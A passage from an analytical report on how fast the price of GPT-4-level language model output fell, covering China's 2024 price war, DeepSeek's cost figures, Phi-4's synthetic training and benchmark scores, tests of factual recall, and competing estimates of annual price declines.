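V2's launch price was 1 yuan, or 14 cents, per million input tokens. That was about a seventieth of what GPT-4 Turbo cost, and other Chinese companies soon cut their own prices:

| Date | Company | Price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao at 0.8 yuan per million tokens |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens, and cuts to eight other models |
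| 21 May | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite free, Hunyuan-Standard input down almost 88% and output down 50% |
| 22 May | iFlytek | some versions of SparkDesk free |

Baidu made its two models free four hours after Alibaba's announcement, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. The Tencent figures are from Zheng (2024), *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. ByteDance advertised its main model as 99.3% cheaper than the industry average (China Daily, 2024).

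KrASIA and Fortune (2025) both credit DeepSeek with starting the price war. Liang said he hadn't expected such a reaction and that ByteDance was the first to really follow, by cutting its flagship model to V2's price. The others may have been responding mainly to ByteDance, as an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence thought Alibaba was. Fortune (2024) pointed out that deep discounts are common in China, and Alibaba, Tencent and JD were already in a price war over cloud computing.

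The biggest cuts were mostly to weaker models. Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Max, which Disruption Banking describes as its equivalent of GPT-4 Turbo, by 67%, to 40 yuan (about $5.60) per million tokens. That was slightly more than OpenAI charged for GPT-4o at the time and 40 times V2's price. Liang similarly complained about Zhipu AI, which cut the price of an entry-level model five days after V2's release but kept its better models expensive. So the headline cuts of 97% or more greatly overstate how much cheaper GPT-4-level models became in China that month.

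### Whether the prices were below cost

Liang said that DeepSeek neither subsidized its prices nor sought large profits, and that V2's price left "just a small profit margin above costs". He thought that the big companies had higher costs and were selling at a loss. DeepSeek's disclosed figures for one day in early 2025 allow a partial check of his claim about DeepSeek's own pricing. The day's serving cost of $87,072 covers both V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and the theoretical revenue assumes that customers paid R1's prices for every token.

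V3 was cheaper than R1, so that total overstates what V3 could have earned. The Decoder reports that 56.3% of the 608 billion input tokens came from a cache. With this figure, the 168 billion output tokens and the prices in TechNode (2025), DeepSeek's launch announcement and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), the same day's traffic can be priced in three ways:

| Price list | Cached input | Other input | Output | Revenue for the day | Revenue divided by cost |
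|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 at launch | $0.014 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $89,000 | 1.0 |
| V3 from February 2025 | $0.07 | $0.27 | $1.10 | $281,000 | 3.2 |
| R1 | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $562,000 | 6.5 |

V3's launch price would have just about covered the cost of the chips, and its regular price would have covered that cost three times over. V2 has fewer active parameters than V3 and had the same launch price, so the small margin Liang described is plausible. But DeepSeek has not published V2's costs, and it may have served V2 less efficiently in May 2024 than it served V3 nine months later.

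DeepSeek's cost figure also looks realistic. LMSYS came within 7% of DeepSeek's published speeds for both input and output, though it had to simulate some of the conditions. At LMSYS's speeds and $2 per chip-hour, the day's traffic would have cost about $56,000. DeepSeek's figure is higher, as expected, because real servers aren't always full and many texts are longer than the 2,000 tokens in LMSYS's main test.

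The disclosure is weak evidence about profits. DeepSeek chose which day to report and assumed the rental price. At night it moves chips from serving to research and training, and the $87,072 seems to cover only the chips used for serving, an average of 1,814. A company with no other work for its chips at night would also have to pay for them while they sat idle.

DeepSeek's biggest omission is how many tokens customers paid for. Its website and app were free, and it gave discounts at night. At V3's regular prices, it would have covered the cost of the chips if customers had paid full price for 31% of input tokens and 31% of output tokens. At the launch price, they would have had to pay for nearly all of them, so DeepSeek probably lost money on its service as a whole during those 45 days, even before counting research, training and staff.

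Liang's claim that his rivals sold at a loss is harder to assess, since he was their competitor and they published no comparable figures. Caixin Global (2024) reported that they were cutting model prices to expand their cloud businesses, which gave them a motive to sell at a loss. Baidu and Tencent offered some models for free, which was certainly below cost.

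## Phi-4, and whether small models really matched GPT-4

Phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Llama 3.3. It is a dense model, so it uses all of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek's larger models use only a small part of theirs. At 4 bits per parameter, Phi-4 takes up about 7 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Its blended price was around 12 cents per million tokens, roughly a 300th of GPT-4's. At those prices, summarizing a million documents would cost about $300 with Phi-4 and $90,000 with GPT-4.

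The GPT-4 scores below come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). The MATH scores cover the full set of problems. PhiBench is Microsoft's internal test and consists mostly of prompts that the team wrote itself.

| Test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86 | 88.1 | 81.8 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
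| GPQA Diamond | 33 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| MATH | – | 74.6 | 73.0 | 66.3 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 67 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| PhiBench | – | 72.4 | 58.7 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| SimpleQA | – | 39.4 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 3.0 |

Phi-4 beat the original GPT-4 by 23 points on GPQA Diamond and came within about a point of it on MMLU. On MATH it scored 16 points higher than the first GPT-4 Turbo, which got 64%. It even beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and MATH. (Llama's MATH and HumanEval scores are about 10 points lower than Meta's own, probably because the test software is strict about how answers are formatted.)

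Phi-4 compares less well in the last two rows. It answered 3% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and 24% for the last GPT-4 Turbo. The original GPT-4 has no SimpleQA score here. On PhiBench, Phi-4 scored slightly below GPT-4o mini, which it had beaten by 15 points on GPQA Diamond. These results raise the question of how Phi-4 got its high scores on the other tests and how much those scores leave out.

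### Training on synthetic text

Microsoft credits Phi-4's scores mainly to its training text, since the design had barely changed from Phi-3. Much of that text is synthetic, meaning a language model wrote it. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes an earlier Microsoft model, phi-1.5, whose training data included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic "textbook-like" text on 20,000 topics. For Phi-4, Microsoft generated 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, totaling about 400 billion tokens.

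| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Times repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Books, papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Synthetic text has an advantage for teaching reasoning. A person writing up a solution to a math problem may put the final answer first, because people can go back and edit. A language model trained on this solution has to predict the answer before seeing any of the working, which is nearly impossible. When a model writes a solution, it predicts each token from the ones before it, so the steps are easier for another model to learn.

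Microsoft selected passages from web pages, books and code for their educational value, and had a model turn them into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning. It started from these passages because simply asking a model for text would have produced repetitive results. A model then criticized and revised the drafts. For code, Microsoft ran and tested the programs. It also took existing code and had a model write instructions that the code would satisfy.

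Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or about 700 per parameter, more than three times Llama 3.3's ratio. Its main training still took less than a seventh as many operations as Llama 3.3's, about 8.4 × 10^23, estimated at 6 operations per parameter per token. This estimate excludes the computation needed to generate the synthetic text.

### How Phi-4 beat its teacher

Much of Phi-4's training text came from OpenAI's models. Abdin and colleagues call one of them, GPT-4o, Phi-4's teacher, yet Phi-4 outscored it on two hard tests. They take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation.

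One method is voting. Microsoft collected tens of millions of problems and solutions, but many had no reliable answer, so it had a model answer each question several times. It dropped a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if they were wildly inconsistent. Otherwise it treated the most common answer as correct. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of 5 attempts will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 attempts 85% of the time. A student model trained on the majority answers would therefore learn from more accurate answers than one trained on single attempts.

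The other method targets what Abdin and colleagues call pivotal tokens, the few tokens that often decide whether a model's step-by-step solution succeeds. In their example, GPT-4o started a math problem with a 31% chance of getting it right. It happened to choose the word "negative" at one point, which made success likely, but another token soon afterward put the solution at risk again. To find such tokens, the software cuts a finished answer into pieces. At each cut, it has the model complete the answer many times and counts how often the result is correct. If the success rate changes sharply across a piece, the software cuts that piece again, until it reaches a single token. Microsoft then trained Phi-4 to prefer tokens that raise the success rate over tokens that lower it in the same place.

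Both methods need questions whose answers someone can check or vote on, so they help most with mathematics, code and exam questions. More than half of the roughly 250,000 pivotal-token examples came from multiple-choice questions, the format of MMLU and GPQA. Training on a test's format is legitimate, but it may raise exam scores more than it improves the model in ordinary use. Phi-4's mediocre result on PhiBench fits that explanation, as does its 63% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions on which GPT-4o mini got 80%.

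### Whether the models had memorized the tests

Contamination could also explain high scores. The questions in popular tests are on the internet, along with many copies and discussions of them. A model that has seen them in training may repeat answers it couldn't have worked out.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this for GSM8k, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The researchers, who work at the training-data company Scale AI, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. A model that can do the arithmetic should score about the same on both sets, while one that has memorized GSM8k should do worse on GSM1k.

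The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were very unlikely to have trained on GSM8k, also did about equally well on both.

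Some newer models were less accurate on the new problems than on GSM8k, by as much as 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, and Phi-2, an ancestor of Phi-4, dropped by 6%. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization, though the link was only moderate.

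This is a reason to distrust Phi scores more than GPT-4's, but the effect was modest. Phi-2 still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. If Phi-4 had lost 6 or even 8 points on GPQA Diamond, it would still have been far ahead of GPT-4. But grade-school arithmetic may not be a good guide to how much memorization helps on harder tests, and Zhang and colleagues finished testing in July 2024, before Phi-4 came out.

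For Phi-4, Microsoft improved its filter for removing test questions from the training data. It also tested the model on the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, American high school math competitions held after it had finished collecting text. Abdin and colleagues ran each model 100 times on all four versions of the exam. Phi-4 scored higher on average than other models of its size and than much larger ones, including GPT-4o. This is good evidence that Phi-4's math ability is real, but little evidence about its performance on GPQA, which had no fresh version.

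### The Densing Law

Phi-4 was one of many small models that did as well on tests as much larger, older ones. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, which later appeared in a journal, tried to turn this pattern into a measurement. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size.

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. If the reference model would need 21 billion parameters to match a model with 7 billion, the smaller model's density is 21 divided by 7, or 3.

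Nobody has trained the reference model at every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimated its scores in two steps:

1. They trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss on worked answers to the test questions, and fitted Hoffmann's formula without its constant term, loss = a / N^α + b / D^β.
2. Most of these models were too weak to beat guessing on the tests themselves. To connect loss to scores, Xiao and colleagues therefore used stronger open models and fitted an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the level of guessing and flat again near the top.

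Used in reverse, the curve converts a model's score into a loss, and the formula converts that loss into a number of parameters, which is the model's effective size. This calculation assumes that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open models, using MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and two other tests, and looked at the highest density reached by each date. Its natural logarithm rose by about 0.007 per day, so the highest density doubled every

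ln 2 / 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months.

One example is MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024. It matched or beat Mistral 7B, which had come out four months earlier and had nearly three times as many parameters.

At that rate, density would have risen about 80-fold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and Phi-4. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a model with about 22 billion should have matched it by then. That is surprisingly close to Phi-4's size. However, GPT-4 wasn't among the 29 models, and OpenAI never confirmed the 1.8 trillion figure.

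Part of the trend comes from training on more data. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion counts as denser even if its developer used the same methods. Overtraining became much more common in these years. The reference sizes for large models are also extrapolated from models with under a billion parameters. Density can only reflect what the tests measure. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of tests, and none of the five they used focuses on recall of obscure facts.

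### What synthetic text leaves out

Microsoft's own experiments showed that synthetic training data can improve a model's reasoning while weakening its factual knowledge. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text and compared it with the 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The new model scored 12 points higher on HumanEval and 5 higher on MATH, but 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Adding rewritten web pages to the training data halved that loss.

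Microsoft could therefore favor reasoning or factual knowledge, within limits, by changing the mixture of training data. Mixtures with even more synthetic text did slightly better on average, but Microsoft kept some ordinary web text in the final mixture to protect the model's knowledge. After the main stage of training, Phi-4 was less than a point behind Phi-3 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

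Phi-4 scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, compared with 7.6% for Phi-3. The later training stages included examples meant to reduce false statements, so Phi-4 may have learned to decline questions that Phi-3 would have guessed at. That could explain some of the gap with Phi-3, but GPT-4o's 36-point lead over Phi-4 is much too large to come from lucky guesses.

### Li's test of obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that small models cannot catch up on facts the way they have on reasoning. A model can learn one method of multiplication and use it on any pair of numbers, but it can't work out when a particular town was founded, so it has to store the year. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier research that Li cites found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, so one such date would take up between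 two and five parameters.

At 2 bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model could store about 3 billion dates if it stored nothing else. But a fact must also appear often enough in the training data for the model to learn it. Li found that models were unusually good at recalling when journals were founded and unusually bad at recalling when towns were. The journal dates were probably easier to learn because citations repeat such details. Larger models seem to need fewer repetitions, so they learn rarer facts.

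To test this, Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from common to very obscure. Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway, tier 3 the year of the Battle of Hastings, tier 5 the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, and tier 7 the country where Tadekho Hill is located (Canada). Li then removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong, leaving 1,311. A model's accuracy is the average of its scores on the seven tiers, with no credit for a wrong answer or a refusal.

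Li then compared accuracy with size for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The best fit was

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(parameters in billions),

so a model with ten times as many parameters gets about 16 points more. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among these models.

The fit can also be used to test the Densing Law. If density doubles every 3.5 months, the figure Li uses, then a model released today should do as well as one released 3.5 months ago with twice the parameters. On Li's questions, doubling the size raises accuracy by about 4.5 points, so accuracy at a fixed size should rise by 4.5 / 3.5, or 1.29 points a month. Among 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.33. The true increase may well be zero, and even the top of the interval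 is about a quarter of the predicted rate.

Li did the same calculation for other tests, using developers' published scores. At a fixed size, models gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, which asks hard science questions, and 0.6 on MMLU. They gained only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which tests memory for facts. The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models, but it agrees with the result of Li's own test.

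This shows that the Densing Law doesn't mean a small new model can do everything a large old one could. It doesn't refute the law itself, which Xiao and colleagues based on other kinds of tests.

### How GPT-4 and the cheaper models compare on facts

Li also tested most of the models that brought the price down. The middle columns cover tier 5, where the models differ a lot. The remaining tier 5 answers were refusals.

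| Model | Accuracy | Tier 5, right | Tier 5, wrong | Size implied by the fit | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.8% | 64% | 16% | 640 billion | 671 billion |
| GPT-4 | 68.6% | 67% | 9% | 620 billion | reportedly 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 56% | 2% | 390 billion | not published |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 48% | 25% | 245 billion | not published |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8% | 30% | 9% | 110 billion | 70 billion |
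| GPT-4o mini | 55.4% | 25% | 48% | 92 billion | not published |
| Phi-4 | 43.2% | 10% | 78% | 16 billion | 14 billion |

Phi-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 did not match GPT-4 on this test. GPT-4o mini scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, despite beating it by 12 to 14 points on MMLU. Free ChatGPT users got a model that was better at most tasks but worse at recalling facts.

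Phi-4 did about as well as Li's fit predicts for a model of its size, so synthetic training text probably isn't the main reason Phi-4 knows so little. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary web text would probably not have come close to GPT-4 either.

DeepSeek-V3 did match GPT-4, at about 1/78 of the blended price. Li found that the accuracy of a mixture-of-experts model follows its total parameters much more closely than its active parameters, presumably because even the experts that a given token doesn't use store facts. V3 can therefore hold as many facts as a very large model while doing only as much computation per token as a fairly small one. GPT-4-level factual knowledge became far cheaper by the end of 2024, but only in models that need hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

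### What the fit says about size

Li also uses the fit in reverse, to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. For GPT-4 it gives

log10(parameters in billions) = (0.686 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 2.792,

or about 620 billion parameters. For GPT-4o the result is 2.591, or about 390 billion. Each estimate could be off by a factor of about three in either direction, so GPT-4 could have anywhere from 200 billion to 2 trillion parameters and GPT-4o from 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. The reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is just inside its range, and Erdil's 200 billion for GPT-4o, which he based on speed and price, is well inside.

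The two methods agree less well on how much smaller GPT-4o is than GPT-4. Erdil estimated a ratio of eight, but Li's figures imply a ratio of only 1.6. A ratio of eight is barely possible given the large errors in both of Li's estimates. GPT-4o also refused about 42% of the tier 5 questions, compared with about 24% for GPT-4, so its score may understate its knowledge. If so, the gap in size would be even smaller. These results are some evidence that GPT-4o has more than 200 billion parameters, or that GPT-4 has fewer than 1.8 trillion.

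The result for GPT-4o mini is more surprising. Its estimated size is 92 billion parameters, with a range of about 29 to 290 billion, far above the 8 billion listed in the MEDEC paper. Llama 3 8B, the open model that OpenAI reportedly compared it with, scored 43.8%, nearly 12 points below GPT-4o mini. Both parameter counts could be right if GPT-4o mini is a mixture of experts with few active parameters and many in total. It would then cost about as much to run as a small model and store about as much knowledge as a medium-sized one.

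### Weaknesses of the method

Refusals can distort these estimates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, down from 72.6% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because it refused 85% of the tier 5 questions. The older model refused 15% and answered most of the rest correctly. The fit puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 1.1 trillion parameters and Sonnet 4 at 49 billion. Hermes 3, which is known to have 405 billion parameters, refused nearly all the tier 5 questions that it didn't get right, and the fit puts it at 22 billion. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower limits.

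The questions also cover a narrow range of knowledge. In the three hardest tiers, 43% ask about computer scientists and their work, which few GPT-4 users needed to know about. Li assigned questions to tiers by which of six models could answer them, which favors those six. The open models with a trillion or more parameters come from only two families, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, so the fit is least reliable for the largest models.

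The first version of the paper, from April 2026, had more serious problems. It estimated that GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two main errors. Li had subtracted points for wrong answers but had set any tier's negative score to zero, contrary to what the paper said. This helped small models that guessed a lot, which flattened the fit and inflated the estimates for large models. Also, 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both errors reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC didn't believe that number either, and took the difference as a sign that the method's estimates were unreliable.

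Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. He agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes ambiguous questions and gives ranges. Its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 720 billion parameters to 390 billion, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

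The finding that factual memory didn't improve at a fixed model size is much more solid. It depends only on open models with published sizes, not on guesses about OpenAI. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the calculation with adjustments for the developer and model family, without the models Li had used to set the tiers, and with both ways of scoring. The monthly change stayed close to zero every time. They agreed with the result but described it more narrowly than Li had, as a finding about rare facts.

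### Whether search can supply the missing facts

A model may not need to remember obscure facts if it can look them up. Even GPT-4o got most SimpleQA questions wrong, so any of these models needs a search tool to answer such questions reliably. The quality of the answers then depends on how well the model uses the documents it finds.

Abdin and colleagues tested this with questions accompanied by about 8,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles in shuffled order. Phi-4 scored 58% and GPT-4o 67%. The results aren't strictly comparable with those from SimpleQA, because the questions were different and the models may have been able to answer some of them without the articles. Still, the 9-point gap is far smaller than the 36-point gap on SimpleQA, and documents clearly make up for much of Phi-4's lack of factual knowledge.

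Phi-4 was worse than GPT-4o at ranking search results by relevance, scoring 65 to GPT-4o's 75 with 8,000 tokens of text and 54 to 74 with 16,000. It also did worse at answering questions about a single long document, scoring 27 to GPT-4o's 37 with 8,000 tokens. Search narrows the gap in factual knowledge, but a model that is worse at ranking and reading documents benefits less from it.

A model also has to recognize when it needs to search. On Li's tier 5, Phi-4 gave a wrong answer 78% of the time and refused only about 12% of the time, although many of the questions included an explicit invitation to say that it didn't know. GPT-4 was wrong 9% of the time. If Phi-4 is as overconfident in deciding whether to search as it is in answering, it will often skip the search and make something up. A developer can avoid this by making it search before every answer, but many of those searches will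 be unnecessary.

Search also uses up some of the saving. Suppose a question and its answer take 50 tokens each. Without search, the answer would cost 0.45 cents with GPT-4 and 0.06 cents with GPT-4o at its August 2024 price. If Phi-4 first reads 8,000 tokens of documents, the tokens cost about 0.1 cents, before any fee for the search. That is still less than a quarter of GPT-4's price, compared with a 300th when Phi-4 doesn't use search, but GPT-4o is cheaper for questions it can answer without search.

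Web search also needs an internet connection and sends queries to someone else, which defeats much of the purpose of running a model on your own laptop. Users could instead search a stored copy of Wikipedia, which would cover the founding of Eliot, Maine, but not everything GPT-4 had learned from the rest of the web.

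## How fast the price fell, and why

GPT-4 cost between 2.5 and about 310 times as much as the cheaper models described so far. The table lists their blended prices by date, with the MMLU scores from earlier sections.

| Model | Date of price | Blended price | Times cheaper than GPT-4 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | – | 86% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 2.5 | 85% |
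| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | $0.18 | 214 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5 | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.53 | 71 | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 143 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $4.38 | 8.6 | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | August 2024 | $0.13 | 286 | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | about $0.72 | 52 | 86% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 310 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3, launch discount | December 2024 | $0.18 | 214 | 89% |
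| DeepSeek-V3, regular price | February 2025 | $0.48 | 78 | 89% |

Flash's first price combines the original prices that the news site Verdict reported, $0.35 for input and $1.05 for output. For Llama 3.3, the table uses the median price that Epoch AI lists for companies hosting Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size.

For more than a year, GPT-4 Turbo was the only model in the table cheaper than GPT-4. The lowest price then dropped from $15 to 13 cents between May and August 2024, and was 12 cents by December. Most of the lowest prices belong to models that scored below GPT-4 on MMLU. Buyers who required GPT-4's MMLU score got a smaller discount, at least until DeepSeek-V3 came out.

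### The fall depends on the test

Epoch AI's data make it possible to look up the cheapest model that scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each test.

| Test | End of May 2024 | Times cheaper | End of 2024 | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | $5.25, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | $2.19, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | $0.50, Claude 3 Haiku | 75 | $0.12, Phi-4 | 310 |
| MATH, level 5 | $0.53, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71 | $0.12, Phi-4 | 310 |
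| HumanEval | $0.50, Claude 3 Haiku | 75 | $0.10, Llama 3.1 8B | 375 |
| Chatbot Arena | $0.53, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71 | $0.07, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | over 500 |

The May column uses corrected dates for two of Epoch AI's prices. Flash's price cut took effect on 12 August 2024, according to Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced Gemini 1.5 Pro's cut, which took effect on 1 October. Before that, Pro cost $3.50 for input and $10.50 for output. Epoch AI lists the reduced prices, $0.13 for Flash and $2.19 for Pro, from May 2024, which would put the fall by then at nearly 290 times on Chatbot Arena and 17 times on MMLU.

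At the end of 2024, GPT-4-level output was 17 times cheaper by one test and over 500 times cheaper by another. Much of this gap comes from whether small models happened to score above or below GPT-4 on each test. Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 all fell between one and eight points short of GPT-4's MMLU score, so none of them counted as matching it. The investment firm a16z used a cutoff of 83% instead of 86% and found that the price had fallen by a factor of 62 by November 2024.

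The MMLU figure also depends on whose scores are used. Meta measured Llama 3.1 70B at 86.0%, a tie with GPT-4, but its score in Epoch AI's data is below the cutoff. If it were counted, the price of GPT-4's MMLU level would have fallen by a factor of 52 by July 2024. Epoch AI's data have no MMLU score for DeepSeek-V3. With DeepSeek's own score of 88.5%, the price would have fallen by a factor of 214 by the end of 2024, based on the model's launch price. So the factor of 17 is probably too low, and the true MMLU figure is closer to those for the other tests than the table suggests.

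HumanEval has the opposite problem, since even GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed GPT-4's launch score of 67% by June 2023. That score matches OpenAI's March 2023 result for the base model, while most of the later scores come from Artificial Analysis. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84% or more in OpenAI's later tests, so 67% may have been an unusually low threshold.

### Epoch AI's annual rates

In March 2025, Epoch AI used these data to estimate how fast prices were falling. Its method has three steps:

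1. Choose a test and a threshold, which is the score of a model that set a record on that test.
2. Go through the models in order of release. Keep each one that reaches the threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that reached it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the kept prices, ln(price) = a − b × t, where t is the time in years. The price then falls by a factor of e^b per year.

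For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, this keeps six models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-4. The fitted line runs from $53 in March 2023 to 8 cents in December 2024. That makes b about 3.7, so the price falls 40 times per year. The line is steeper than the prices at its two ends, which went from $37.50 to 12 cents, or about 26 times per year. (Flash's wrong date matters little here, because Mistral NeMo, another small model, reached the same price in July.)

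The same calculation with the other fitted prices gives a price decline of about 16 times per year for GPT-4's level on MMLU, 36 on HumanEval, 72 on MATH level 5 and 77 on Chatbot Arena. Across all the tests and thresholds, Epoch AI found rates from 9 to 900 times per year, with a median of 50.

The 900-fold annual fall matches the trend line for the price of GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, which is fitted to only four models over seven months. In those months the price per million tokens fell by a factor of about 60, from $7.50 for GPT-4o to 12 cents for Phi-4. To fall 900-fold, it would have had to keep dropping at the same pace for another five months, to about a cent.

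The rates are also less independent than they look, because the study has only 36 different price observations and a few cheap models, especially Flash and Phi-4, appear in most of the fits. If Phi-4's training made it better at exam questions than at ordinary work, as its results on other tests suggest, several of the steepest rates are too high for the same reason.

### Pricing whole benchmark runs

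The price per token can mislead if newer models use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token.

They took token counts from Epoch AI's tests and historical prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. For each model they used the cheapest provider. They then fitted the formula

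ln(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(Y / (1 − Y)) + β₂ × t,

where Y is the model's score as a fraction and t is the date. The second term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ gives the change in price at a constant score.

The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price. The tests are GPQA Diamond, practice versions of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software.

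| Test | Fall per year | 90% interval | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a fall of 5 to 10 times per year. The SWE-bench result rests on only 13 prices and is consistent with no fall at all. Prices clearly fell for the other two tests, but far more slowly than Epoch AI's median of 50 times per year.

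Gundlach et al. give three reasons for the difference. One is that they price whole runs and so count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI had compared the two measures and found that the cost of its evaluations fell about as fast as the price per token. The largest gap among six trends was between rates of 200 and 400 times per year. But Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price data, so its check probably missed the models that matter most to Gundlach's argument.

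Another reason is that the studies cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast when the technology was new, before their data begin. Epoch AI's results don't support this in general, because its median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold per year when it dropped all data from before January 2024. But for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, Claude 3 Haiku had already cut the price 75-fold by March 2024, so Gundlach's data start after most of the fall. They also end eight months later than Epoch AI's, and prices seem to have fallen more slowly in those months.

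The last reason, and probably the most convincing of the three for the most extreme rates, is the number of models. The main GPQA fit uses 53 prices, while Epoch AI's lines often use only four to seven, so a single very cheap model can change their slopes a lot.

The two studies also differ in that Epoch AI estimates a separate rate for each level of performance, while Gundlach's formula uses one rate for all of them. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest, which probably includes GPT-4's score of 33%. So they too found very fast falls, but only for levels of performance that had recently been expensive.

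### Other measured rates

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, also measures the cost of complete attempts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task. In 2025, Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about 0.14 cents per task, over 400 times less. Across all levels of performance, the cost halved roughly every two months, which is a factor of about 64 per year. This is close to Epoch AI's median, so counting every token does not by itself make the measured price decline slow.

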